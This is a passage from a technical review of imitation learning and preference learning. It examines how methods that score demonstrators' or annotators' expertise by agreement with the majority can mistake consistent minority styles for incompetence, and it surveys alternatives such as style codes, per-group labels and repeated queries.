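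Letting expertise vary from state to state can make things worse for a consistent minority, although it was meant for people who are good at some parts of a job and bad at others. A single score protected the two people because lowering it worsened the fit wherever they agreed with the rest. With state-dependent scores, training can set their ρ near 1 in the states where they agree and near 0 in the states where they differ. The loss is then 2.77 per disputed step, compared with 5.00 for keeping both ways. This holds however few disputed states there are, so even people who differ in only one state in twenty can lose their influence in that state.

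This can happen only if the lists of skills separate the disputed states from the rest. Two entries are enough, one for the states where everybody agrees and one for the states where they don't, and Beliaev and colleagues used lists of that length. The two people would then be scored as competent in general but poor at handing over fragile objects. That result is plausible enough to be believed, and it is more misleading than low scores on every skill.

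### Steps count, people don't

The eight outweigh the two only because each person recorded the same number of steps. ILEED's training objective averages over every recorded state-action pair, so each person's share of the objective is their share of the recorded steps. Suppose each of the eight records n steps and each of the two records k × n. Scoring the two as random adds 2k × 1.39 × n to the total loss, and scoring the eight as random adds 8 × 1.39 × n, where 1.39 is ln 4. If k is greater than 4, scoring the eight as random gives the lower loss, so the policy always moves slowly and the method gives eight of the ten people an expertise of zero.

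In the table of minority sizes, "2 in 10" therefore means a fifth of the recorded steps, not a fifth of the demonstrators. A single person who recorded all weekend, or a computer program that ran nonstop, could count as a majority.

The recording equipment can also affect the result. If it stores the arm's position at a fixed rate, a hand-over that takes three times as long produces three times as many steps. This gives slow demonstrators unintended extra weight, even when everyone records the same number of hand-overs. The six people in the robot-arm collection made 50 recordings each, which doesn't guarantee equal numbers of steps. In the grid-world simulations, Beliaev and colleagues collected the same number of steps from every demonstrator.

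Pan and colleagues also weight people by the size of their recordings when they train the program that predicts who made each step. But LEOS-IL doesn't automatically treat the larger group as skilled, because it uses the expert's answers to determine which group is skilled.

Dividing each person's contribution by the number of steps they recorded easily corrects for volume. This counts people instead of steps, so with four actions the eight win again. The correction removes an accident of data collection but doesn't change what happens to whichever side is smaller.

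### When the action is a movement

For a robot arm, ILEED represents the best policy in each state as a mixture of several bell curves, each centred on one movement. A low ρ widens all the curves by the same factor, so in this model an unskilled person aims for the same movements as everyone else but makes larger errors. The two slow demonstrators' skill scores depend first on how many curves the mixture contains.

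The policy's single curve can have only one centre. Cloning would put it a fifth of the way from the fast speed to the slow one, at a speed that none of the ten people used. ILEED would put it close to the fast speed and treat the slow people as trying for that speed and missing. If the gap between the two speeds is three times the typical variation (standard deviation) in one person's speed, the slow demonstrators get a ρ of about 0.1. Their consistency doesn't help them, because a curve wide enough to reach the slow speed fits fifty identical slow movements and fifty scattered ones equally well if their average squared distance from its centre is the same.

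With two or more curves, the policy can place one over each speed, but this may not give the lowest loss. Dividing the mixture 80–20 adds the same 5.00 per step to the loss as before. Widening the curve for the two people adds less than that unless the speeds are about twelve standard deviations apart. If an action consists of seven numbers instead of one, such as the movements of several joints, and the groups differ in only one of them, the required gap falls below three standard deviations. Widening then increases the spread of all seven numbers, including the six on which the two people match everybody else.

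A mixture also needs enough curves to give the slow approach its own. If the eight fast demonstrators approach the cup from several directions, those directions may use up the available curves, and the slow approach will have to share one.

### The same mistake with comparisons

People also teach machines by comparing things. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fitting language models to people's judgments, annotators choose the better of two answers. A program then infers a reward, a number for how good each answer is, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high reward. To allow for annotators of unequal quality, several methods give annotator i a rationality coefficient β_i and assume that the person prefers a to b with probability

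P(a over b) = σ(β_i × (r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the reward and σ is the same S-shaped function as in ILEED. As in IRLEED, a coefficient of zero means random choice, while someone with a high one almost always picks the answer with the higher reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe β as a measure of an annotator's reliability or expertise. They also note that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. The formula lets annotators differ only in β. Because r has no subscript, everyone has the same reward, and β has to account for whatever makes a person's choices depart from it.

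Suppose the shared reward is already fixed and the two answers in every pair differ in reward by the same amount, g. If a person's choices match the reward in a share c of the pairs, the best-fitting coefficient is

β = ln(c / (1 − c)) / g

which is the log-odds weight from the voting problem, divided by the gap. Take an annotator who prefers short answers and gives the same verdict every time. If the shared reward favours the longer answer in half the pairs and the shorter one in the rest, the annotator reverses half of them. Then c is 0.5 and β is 0. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair gets the same coefficient. From then on, neither person's choices have any influence on the reward.

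A single consistent disagreement can sharply lower a very high coefficient. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a system that asks three professors which kinds of paper are relevant to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8, those on benchmarks 5 and those on theory 1. The professors' coefficients (β) are 0, 0.01 and 50, and the paper describes the last professor as "highly accurate". A professor who is just as decisive as the last one, but thinks benchmark papers are more relevant than application papers, would reverse one of the three possible pairs and agree on the other two. If each pair comes up equally often and the rewards are held fixed, the best-fitting β for this professor is about 0.26. With that β, the formula predicts that the professor will choose theory over applications about one time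 in seven, when in fact they would always choose applications.

Freedman and colleagues also give a way to estimate β, in which every teacher judges the same pair repeatedly. If P is how often a teacher picks the item of lower value, the estimate is ln(1/P − 1), up to a scale that is the same for all the teachers. A teacher who picks at random has P = 0.5 and an estimate of 0, while a teacher who always disagrees about that pair has P = 1 and an estimate of minus infinity. This difference is lost only when someone pools different pairs, and the dissenter's reversals on some of them cancel the agreements on others.

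Freedman and colleagues define β as zero or more, so even when it is estimated from one pair, a dissenter whose choices would fit a negative value gets zero. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, β can be any real number, but a negative value makes the program count the person's choices in reverse, so it treats a preference for short answers as evidence that long ones are better.

Freedman and colleagues say that their method is for teachers who share one set of values, and they leave differing values to other work. They tested the estimate on simulated teachers with coefficients of 0.01 and 1 who answered according to the formula, and the mean squared error was 0.061. This result supports the estimate for people who differ only in accuracy. They also warn that biased coefficients could lead the system to ask some groups less often and leave out their perspectives. A method that chooses whom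 to ask is particularly vulnerable to this, because the people it stops asking no longer give the answers that might have corrected their scores.

Programs usually have to learn the reward and the coefficients together, which can start a loop like the one in the hand-over table. A low β gives a person's choices less influence on the reward. The reward then moves towards everyone else's choices, so the person's choices match it less often.

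Liu and colleagues consider one fixed β per annotator too restrictive and describe methods that let it vary with the type of question or with a person's background. Letting β vary by question type has the same weakness as state-dependent expertise, since it can discount people on the very questions where their values differ. Letting it vary by background could be worse, because if older annotators prefer a more formal tone than the shared reward allows for, the model can fit this by treating older people as less rational. The survey also covers models that give people separate rewards, which represent the difference in the reward itself.

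### Scatter and repetition

Some real annotators score too low for carelessness to easily explain. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable people were in MultiPref, a collection of judgments about language-model answers. The average score is 0.646. Most people score between 0.5 and 0.8, which the paper describes as better than random, and a long tail scores below 0.4. If guessing would score 0.5, an inattentive person should score close to that. Someone who scores well below it must be disagreeing systematically, unless they judged so few answers that chance could explain the score. They may have misread the scale, or they may want something else from an answer. The paper calls their reliability extremely low and treats the spread of scores as a reason to give such people less weight.

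The pattern of a person's departures would help separate these people from careless ones, because slips scatter while chosen differences recur in the same situations. In the hand-over example, the person who bungles 60% of the steps would take the same action on two visits to the same state only 28% of the time (0.4² for the majority's action plus 0.2² for each of the other three), while the careful demonstrator would do so every time. ILEED's score and the rationality coefficient are the same for both because, once the shared policy or reward is settled, each depends only on how often and how far a person departs from it.

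*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a reliability score that does use repetition. It checks whether each annotator gives the same answer at another time, when the question is reworded and when the options are reordered. It treats changed answers as a product of the procedure, and stable answers that differ between people as differences in preference. The coin-tosser therefore scores badly and the annotator who likes short answers scores well. For labelling tasks, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, similarly warn that consensus-based methods can make good annotators look bad.

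Novices can repeat a mistake, so a high self-consistency score doesn't prove competence. Giving a minority full weight also does little for them if the model still has only one reward. Suppose all ten people judge the hand-overs instead of performing them, and all have the same β. The eight who prefer the fast hand-over still outnumber the two who don't, so it gets the higher reward, and a robot that maximises this reward moves fast every time.

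## The case for modelling different goals and styles separately

A program that learns from many demonstrators can look for patterns in how people differ from the majority before counting those differences as errors. If several people differ in the same way in the same situations, the program can learn a separate policy or reward for them instead of fitting one to everybody. It then judges each person's skill by how reliably they carry out their own group's way of doing the task.

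This makes a large difference to the ten demonstrators. ILEED's single policy had to treat every slow hand-over as a new one-in-five event, so scoring the two slow people as random fitted better. Suppose instead that each person has one lasting style, fast with probability 80% and slow with probability 20%. The log-likelihood of all the recordings is then

8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 = −5.00

however many steps each person records, because the model has to explain each person's style only once. Scoring the two as random still adds −2.77 for every step that each person records. With one step each, the random explanation fits better. With two, the totals are −5.00 and −5.55, so separate styles fit better, and every further step widens the gap. Repetition now counts in the slow demonstrators' favour.

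### Codes for styles and for people

The simplest design is to sort the recordings into groups and train a model on each. Nikolaidis and colleagues did this in 2015 with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of k group averages. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) finds the groups and learns the behaviour at the same time.

InfoGAIL extends a method that trains two programs, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the recorded ones, and the policy learns to produce actions that the discriminator can't tell apart from the recorded ones. InfoGAIL also gives the policy a randomly chosen code, such as 1 or 2, at the start of each run. A third program learns to infer the code from the policy's actions, and the policy gets extra reward when the inference is correct. Without this extra reward, the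 policy could ignore the code and blend all the styles together.

Li and colleagues tested this on 80 recordings from a racing simulator, in which the driver passed another car on the left or the right. Without labels for the two sides, InfoGAIL put 81.9% of the steps in the correct group. Guessing would give 50%, k-means reached 55.4%, and a neural-network classifier reached 90.8%. The older method without codes combined two sensible manoeuvres into a bad one, learning to pass on the right and then swing suddenly to the left.

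Users of InfoGAIL must set the number of codes and how common each one is in advance. Li and colleagues made all the codes equally common, which could distort an uneven split. For example, 80% of the ten demonstrators' hand-overs are fast. If a policy uses two codes equally often and one always produces fast hand-overs, the other must produce them 60% of the time to match that rate, so neither code would reproduce the slow demonstrators. The codes also don't measure skill. Li and colleagues list both expertise and preferred strategy as hidden causes of variation, and a code could stand for either.

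Paleja and Gombolay objected in their 2019 paper that clustering leaves each model with only part of the data and doesn't account for people who combine several styles. They trained one network on everybody's recordings and gave each person an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network takes as an extra input. For a new person, the program keeps the network fixed and adjusts only that person's embedding as it observes what they do. The network can therefore use all the data to learn the rules that everyone follows, while the embedding captures what is particular to one person.

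On recordings of the strategy game StarCraft II, this reduced the prediction loss by almost 10% compared with a network that treated all players alike. The embedding is unreliable until the program has enough data on a player, so Paleja and Gombolay suggest starting with an ordinary network and switching once the embedding settles. They also tried passing the embeddings to a second network that predicts how well a player will do. In this preliminary test, the second network did worse than a comparable one without the embeddings, which suggests that an embedding that helps predict a player's next move does not necessarily help predict how well they will play.

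### One task, several strategies

Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation, or MSRD, separates the aim that people share from the way they prefer to pursue it. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward behind strategy i as

R_i = R_0 + α_i × S_i

where R_0 rewards the task itself, S_i rewards the strategy, and α_i sets how much the strategy counts. In tennis, R_0 would reward winning and S_i might reward coming to the net after a serve. To separate the two parts, training penalises large values of S_i, as IRLEED does with personal deviations. This encourages whatever the strategies have in common to end up in R_0.

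IRLEED leaves those deviations out of its final policy, whereas MSRD trains a policy for each strategy on the shared reward plus that strategy's deviation. MSRD's training objective counts each strategy once, regardless of how many people use it. Two slow demonstrators would therefore influence the shared reward as much as eight fast ones.

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart balances a pole, and the 20 strategies included leaning the pole to the left or right. In the other, a one-legged robot moves forward by hopping or crawling. MSRD's estimates of the task reward correlated with the true reward at 0.998 on the first task and 0.943 on the second, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for a standard method that fits one reward to all the recordings.

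The strategy rewards were harder to recover. On the pole task, their average correlation with the true preferences was 0.779, compared with 0.635 when the standard method learned from each strategy separately. The difference had a p-value of 0.043 in a one-sided test, or about 0.09 in a two-sided test, so this is weaker evidence than the result for the task reward.

The simulations suited MSRD well. Chen and colleagues produced the demonstrations by adding a reward for variety to the task reward, the same kind of sum that MSRD assumes. They also supplied the strategy labels and assumed that every demonstrator was nearly optimal.

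In a test with a real robot, ten students guided its arm through three table-tennis strokes. The researchers kept a recording only if the ball landed on the opponent's side and the movement closely resembled the assigned stroke. The robot learned all three strokes and returned 90% of the balls with its best one. The test shows that a robot can learn several competent styles from different people, but not whether MSRD can distinguish a competent style from a poor one, because the researchers removed the failures before training.

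### Reliability within a school of thought

Researchers who collect answers from the public have long had to deal with both careless work and honest disagreement. In *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu (2012) warned that existing methods could underrate a worker whose reasonable answer differs from the supposed correct one. They use "school of thought" to mean a group of workers who give the same valid answer.

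Their method estimates reliability without first estimating a correct answer. It uses the distances between workers' answers to estimate how many people share worker i's school on task k, and then models that number as

group size = λ_i × μ_k + noise

where λ_i is the worker's reliability and μ_k is the clarity of the task. Workers who keep landing in large groups get a high λ, and tasks that split people into many small groups get a low μ.

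A worker's reliability therefore still depends on how many people agree with them. If the ten demonstrators split eight to two on every task, the two slow ones get a quarter of the others' reliability. An eleventh person whose answers never matched anyone's would get an eighth of the majority's reliability. This ranks the slow demonstrators above someone who answers at random, but below the majority. Tian and Zhu also warn that their method may fail when there are only a few possible answers, because careless workers will then agree by chance. They solve this by joining several questions into one, which has a similar effect to giving ILEED's robot more actions.

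In Tian and Zhu's experiment, 402 workers did nine tasks, such as counting objects and picking out beautiful photographs. One picture contained 65 small human-shaped drawings. Many workers counted 65, but a small group answered zero, presumably because they didn't think drawings counted as humans. Tian and Zhu report that their method always rates the workers who answered 65 above those who answered zero, which they present as an advantage over a method whose result varied with its starting values. This does help find the intended number. The five highest-rated workers gave an average of 65, compared with 53.7 for all 402. But the workers who answered zero may have counted carefully under a different reading of the question, and the method still rates them as less reliable.

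### A separate true answer for each group

MACE (Hovy et al., 2013) is a counterpart to ILEED for labels. It assumes that every item has one true label. An annotator gives that label with probability θ, their competence, and otherwise "spams", picking a label out of personal habit regardless of the item.

NUTMEG, the model by Ivey and colleagues, changes this by giving each group its own true label for every item. If T_ik is group k's true label for item i, the probability that annotator j from that group chooses label a is

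θ_j × [1 if a = T_ik, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a)

where ξ_j(a) is how often annotator j picks a when spamming. If the ten people judge hand-overs, MACE can explain the two who prefer slow ones only as less competent, but NUTMEG can give all ten a θ near 1. Someone has to supply each annotator's group. The program then searches for the competence values and spamming habits that make all the labels most probable, and estimates the groups' true labels along with them.

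Ivey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five annotations. The researchers varied how often the groups held opposite opinions, from never to always, and raised the average rate of spam from zero to 25%. Because they had created the annotators, they knew each group's true opinion and each annotator's true competence.

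The researchers compared NUTMEG with majority vote, the Dawid–Skene model, MACE and two related models. As the groups disagreed more often, the other five methods stayed accurate for the majority but became less accurate for the minority. Any method that produces one label per item has this problem. If its label always matches the majority's opinion and the groups disagree on 40% of the items, it can be right for the minority on only 60% of them. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's opinions without losing much accuracy for the majority. It was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose to its highest level.

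Much of that gap comes from a lack of data. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, about 33% of items have no minority annotators and another 41% have only one. So on most items, the model can't compare a minority annotator's label with another from the same group.

NUTMEG was also better at identifying competent people. The average correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

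Ivey and colleagues see this as support for their warning that older models can make good annotators look bad, but the support is indirect. The correlations did not differ significantly between majority and minority members. However, if MACE lowered every minority member's competence score by the same amount, the minority's correlation would not change, because the ranking within the group would stay the same. Comparing the average scores of equally competent people in the two groups would measure the mistake more directly.

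The simulation also builds in the distinction that the model has to find. Spammers choose at random, members of a group share one true opinion, and NUTMEG is given each person's group. Every departure shared by a group is valid by design, the reverse of the tests by Pan and colleagues. NUTMEG's results show that a model can separate opinion from carelessness when the two look different and the groups are known.

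### Politeness and offensiveness

Ivey and colleagues got mixed results with real annotators. They used POPQUORN, a collection of ratings whose annotators had reported details such as age, race and education. They trained language models to predict how each demographic group would label a text, then compared the predictions with labels from people whose ratings were not in the training data.

Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness better than models trained on majority-vote labels, MACE's labels or everyone's original labels. The comparison with MACE doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the models trained on NUTMEG's labels also had a separate output for each group, while those trained on MACE's had one output for everybody. Separate outputs can't explain the whole gain, though, because a model with an output for every annotator also did worse than the NUTMEG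 models.

For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues attribute this to a lack of systematic differences between the demographic groups. They read through the texts and found many that individuals could reasonably disagree about, such as an encouraging remark containing a swear word. Two people of the same age and education may react differently to that remark, and NUTMEG would then have to treat at least one of them as spamming.

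### When bungling passes for a style

A model that allows for different styles can also treat errors as style. If each demonstrator's policy is whatever that person does, nothing they do counts as a mistake. A personal policy fits the person who bungles 60% of the steps at random exactly as well as a skill score of 0.2 does. A novice who always lets go of the cup too early is even easier to mistake for someone with a distinct style. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that a personal term like MSRD's might also describe suboptimal behaviour.

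When the two groups in NUTMEG's simulation almost never disagreed, the model overestimated how often they did, which means it treated some spam as differences of opinion. When they disagreed almost all the time, it underestimated how often they did. Ivey and colleagues think this happens because even one unexpected label can pull an extreme estimate towards the middle, and spam produces more such labels.

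Modellers can guard against splitting people into too many groups by making new groups less likely. Tian and Zhu don't fix the number of schools in advance, but their model makes a worker more likely to join a large school than to start a new one. They also estimated workers' reliability from the photograph tasks and checked the scores on other tasks. In most comparisons, the workers rated most reliable gave more consistent counts than those rated least reliable. A similar check on styles would test whether someone's past departures help predict their next one. It would screen out people who err at random, but not a novice who always lets go too early.

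Requiring several people to share a style doesn't fully solve this either, because people can learn the same mistake. *Learning from Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2012) notes that some groups of sources are less reliable than others and may give wrong information, by accident or on purpose, so it estimates a reliability for each group. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (2013) does the same for workers who share a source of information, and lets each worker's reliability vary around the group's. In such a model, robot operators who all learned the same clumsy grip would form an unreliable group.

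Both models assume that each question has a true answer. For a robot, the result of the task can sometimes serve as that answer, as it did when Chen and colleagues kept only the strokes that returned the ball. A robot's designers could check whether the cup arrived without spilling, and treat differences in speed as style only among successful hand-overs. This would identify the novice who lets go too early, but only if the cup falls.

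### Small groups need more data

Every additional group leaves fewer recordings or labels for each. Ivey and colleagues measured this in a second simulation, with an average spam rate of 10% and groups that disagreed on 20% of the items. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five annotations per item were enough for NUTMEG to recover the minority's opinions with 92% accuracy. A 10% minority would have needed more than 15. Assigning the majority's opinion to the minority would be right on 80% of the items, so NUTMEG's gain was 12 percentage points.

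The difference between five and 15 annotations comes largely from which annotators happen to see an item. A 30% minority with five annotations per item and a 10% minority with 15 both give an average of one and a half minority annotators per item. The share of items with no minority annotator is 17% in the first case and 21% in the second, where it takes 17 annotations per item to bring the share down to 17%.

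Choosing annotators deliberately would cost much less than recruiting more at random. If two people from each of the two groups labelled every item, each item would have only four annotations. Ivey and colleagues also recommend making sure that each group labels enough items. In their test on real data, they removed groups with 5% or less of the annotations, so that test can't show how NUTMEG treats very small minorities.

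Some groups are also missing because of how researchers recruit. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger crowd workers. No model can recover these views from a pool with almost no older people.

A model needs less data from each group if it learns what the groups have in common from all of them. Personalised embeddings do this with a shared network, and MSRD does it with a shared task reward. The two slow demonstrators would then only need to provide data about their speed, because the robot can also learn how to grip a cup from the other eight.

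### Finding the groups

Many datasets identify annotators only by number. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators using only these numbers and the labels. They calculate how often each pair agrees and cluster those who tend to agree. They then train a model to predict each cluster's labels and take a majority vote of the predictions. Their study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, with labels for sentiment, emotion and hate speech.

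The number of clusters depends on how many people labelled each item. In one dataset, 11 annotators classified the sentiment of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, with at least three people per post, so the method formed three clusters. The 11 annotators might have held two viewpoints, or five. Fixing the number this way limits over-splitting but doesn't show that the clusters correspond to real differences of opinion.

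On this dataset, clustering raised macro F1 (performance averaged over the three possible labels) from 23.5, for a model trained on majority labels, to as much as 71.8. The gain is hard to interpret because the majority model seems to have learned almost nothing. Since 55% of the posts were labelled negative, labelling every post negative would score about 23.7. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against the majority's labels, so a perfect score would mean reproducing the majority's view on every post. The results therefore can't show that clustering recovers what a minority thinks, though they may show that it makes training more stable.

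Researchers can also ask annotators about themselves, but annotators may not want to answer. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, looked for less intrusive questions. They predicted how offensive individual annotators would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.88 when the program had only the text. Adding demographic details such as race, gender and political views reduced it to 0.79. Replacing those details with answers about online habits and experiences gave the same error. Using both kinds of information reduced it to 0.69.

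The online questions can therefore replace the demographic ones without reducing accuracy, but using both sets improves accuracy more than using either alone. The online questions can be sensitive too, since one asks whether the person has ever been a target of toxic content. The full set of answers also comes close to identifying people. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator.

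They also argue for using group information because members of the group a text might harm are usually well placed to judge it, since they are affected and probably know most about such harm. Their program first predicts which group a text targets and then how annotators from that group would rate it. This reduced the error in predicting the group's average rating by 22%. On this view, the majority may be the less skilled judges, and a method that scores people by agreement with the majority would then rank less skilled judges above more skilled ones.

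Demographic groups are still often a poor guide to individual judgments. Ivey and colleagues note that earlier studies found large demographic effects in some datasets and very small ones in others, and their own result for offensiveness is consistent with small effects. This is more a reason to avoid using age or education as a stand-in for viewpoint than a reason to avoid judging people within groups, since NUTMEG accepts any grouping. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by their behaviour instead, though they have not tested this. For the hand-overs, fifty recordings of each person would show who moves slowly far better than their ages would.

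## The case that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Fifty recordings can show that someone always moves slowly without showing why. The person may want to be gentle, or may want to move fast but be afraid of dropping the cup. A method that weights demonstrators by skill treats the slowness as an error, while one that learns a separate policy for each style treats it as a choice. Some researchers argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right, so a learning method has to rely on an assumption or on other evidence.

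### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a very general version of this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward, which assigns a value to each action in each state, and a planner, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A machine observes only the policy and has to infer the reward and planner from it.

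Here are two explanations for someone who always hands things over slowly:

- slow is worth 1 and fast is worth 0, and the person picks the action worth most
- slow is worth 0 and fast is worth 1, and the person picks the action worth least

Two explanations of a person's behaviour can predict exactly the same movements but attribute opposite wishes to the person. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any policy (what the person would do in every state), because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. They assume that the machine already has the person's full policy, so more recordings can't help.

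Because of this ambiguity, a robot that tries to give people what they want could serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward it can't rule out under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible amount.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out that a person always picks the worst action, however far-fetched that seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are even simpler. For example, a program can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which makes every action perfect by definition.

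A realistic explanation needs much more detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The proof that any reward fits any policy is beyond dispute, but it allows planners that nobody would seriously propose. The result about simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments for their conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the useless ones.

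Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the assumptions needed to learn what people want can't come from watching behaviour alone, but they don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

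### What ten people add

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns one person, and comparing several people in the same situations might seem to help. But their theorem applies to each person separately, so the behaviour of the ten demonstrators fits all of these explanations:

| What they want | How well they do it |
|---|---|
| All ten want to move fast | Eight succeed and two fail |
| All ten want to move slowly | Two succeed and eight fail |
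| Eight want to move fast and two slowly | All ten succeed |
| Eight want to move slowly and two fast | All ten fail |

Comparing people shows who behaves differently and in which situations, but a method can explain why only if it assumes that they have something in common. If it assumes that they all share one reward, it must attribute every lasting difference to their planners, and so to skill. If it assumes that they all share one planner that can produce any policy, it must attribute those differences to their rewards, and so to preference. Without limits on the planners or the rewards, any behaviour is consistent with either assumption.

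Real methods do limit the planners they consider, so behaviour can be evidence against those planners. ILEED's unskilled demonstrator picks actions at random. If one of four possible actions is a slow movement, the chance of picking it fifty times in a row is (1/4)⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. ILEED can still attribute the movements to random choice, but a researcher who looked at the recordings could reject that explanation at once. But the repetition could also come from a person who makes the same mistake every time, the kind of error Pan and colleagues allow for. Behaviour can therefore separate preferences from random errors, but not from systematic ones.

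Changing the situation does not fully resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the researchers replace the glass with an unbreakable plastic cup, and the two slow demonstrators speed up. This suggests that they were protecting the glass, provided that people respond sensibly to fragile things. But a nervous novice would also relax with a plastic cup. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about rewards in general. A machine could learn what a perfectly rational person wants by watching them in enough different environments, but when people make mistakes, it can remain uncertain however many tasks it sees.

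### Three populations behind an even split

In the workshop paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask a narrower question about people who compare two options. Suppose many annotators each watch a fast and a slow hand-over and say which is better. The answers are anonymous, each annotator answers only once, and the votes split evenly. At least three very different populations would produce this result.

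| Population | Answers for "fast" | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps never change their minds | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices reveal only the first two columns of percentages, which are the same for all three populations. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test using only such answers, however many are collected, has an error rate of at least 50% for one of the two populations it is meant to tell apart.

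Each population needs a different response. If people's answers are random, averaging them makes sense. If there are two camps, a system could learn a separate preference for each. If nobody has a preference, researchers should probably ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues call these responses denoising, personalising and querying.

They describe each question with three numbers. The average preference, μ, is the share choosing one option minus the share choosing the other. The second number, α, is the share of responses that really reflect no preference. To measure persistent disagreement, τ, they code each answer as +1 or −1 and take the variance across people of the average answer each would give if asked many times. τ is 1 when two equal groups always give opposite answers and 0 when everybody has the same average.

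Forced choices determine μ but leave a range of values for the other two:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For an 80–20 split, μ is 0.6, so α can be anything up to 0.4 and τ anything up to 0.64 − α. At one extreme, a fifth of the people firmly prefer the slow hand-over. At another, nobody prefers it, 60% want the fast one, and the 40% who don't mind split evenly because they have to choose. Forced choices rule out both disagreement and indifference only when everyone gives the same answer.

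### Asking the same person again

Asking some people the same question twice reveals the persistent disagreement. Let D_different be the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree, and D_same the probability that one person gives two different answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that

D_different − D_same = τ/2

With answers coded as +1 and −1, the product of two answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − the average product) / 2. For two different people, the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, it is the average of the squared personal averages, which equals μ² + τ. The probability of disagreement is therefore τ/2 higher for two different people than for one person asked twice.

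Suppose 80% of a large population prefer fast hand-overs and 20% prefer slow ones, and everyone gives their real preference 90% of the time. Then 74% of answers are "fast". Two different people disagree 38.5% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. The gap is 20.5 percentage points, so τ is about 0.41. If everyone instead said "fast" 74% of the time, one answer per person would look the same, but both rates of disagreement would be 38.5% and τ would be 0.

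Saravanan and colleagues tested their approach only on synthetic data. They created three types of question, for which the right response was denoising, personalising or querying, and used the same range of μ for each type. A program then chose a response using estimates of τ and α. For each question, it had 512 single answers, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and the same number of answers with a "no preference" option as repeated pairs. With single answers alone, the program did little better than chance. It chose reliably among the three responses only when it had both kinds of extra data.

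The simulated people followed the assumptions of the proofs, so the test shows that the calculations work, but not that real annotators behave this way. It does suggest that the method needs only a practical amount of data. With 512 single answers and 64 repeated pairs, the estimate of τ in the hand-over example would have a standard error of about 0.10, which is enough to tell 0.41 from 0. Saravanan and colleagues' formal guarantee requires far more data because it has to cover the worst case. For one question as clear-cut as those in their simulation, 95% certainty would take about 9,100 repeated pairs, 36,300 single answers and 570 answers with the extra option.

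The identity also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lasting tendencies are taken into account. Memory can break this assumption. Suppose everyone answers at random the first time, but half of them remember their answer and repeat it. People asked twice would then disagree with themselves only 25% of the time, and τ would be 0.5 in a population with no persistent disagreement.

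Repeated demonstrations also can't separate a preference from a consistent mistake. The novice who always lets go of the cup too early would do so again if asked to repeat the task. Saravanan and colleagues say that τ may reflect different scoring rules or readings of the task as well as different values.

The reverse mistake happens when people with a real preference express it unreliably. Kraus and Kroll warn that long or complex tasks increase the risk of errors from fatigue, and they recommend keeping tasks short or dividing them into small parts. Suppose a tired annotator prefers slow hand-overs but answers half the questions at random. They will contradict themselves in 37.5% of repeats, which is closer to the 50% expected from someone tossing a coin than to the zero expected from a rested person. They would still choose "slow" three times in four, so their preference would show in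 the total, but a filter for inconsistent raters might remove them first.

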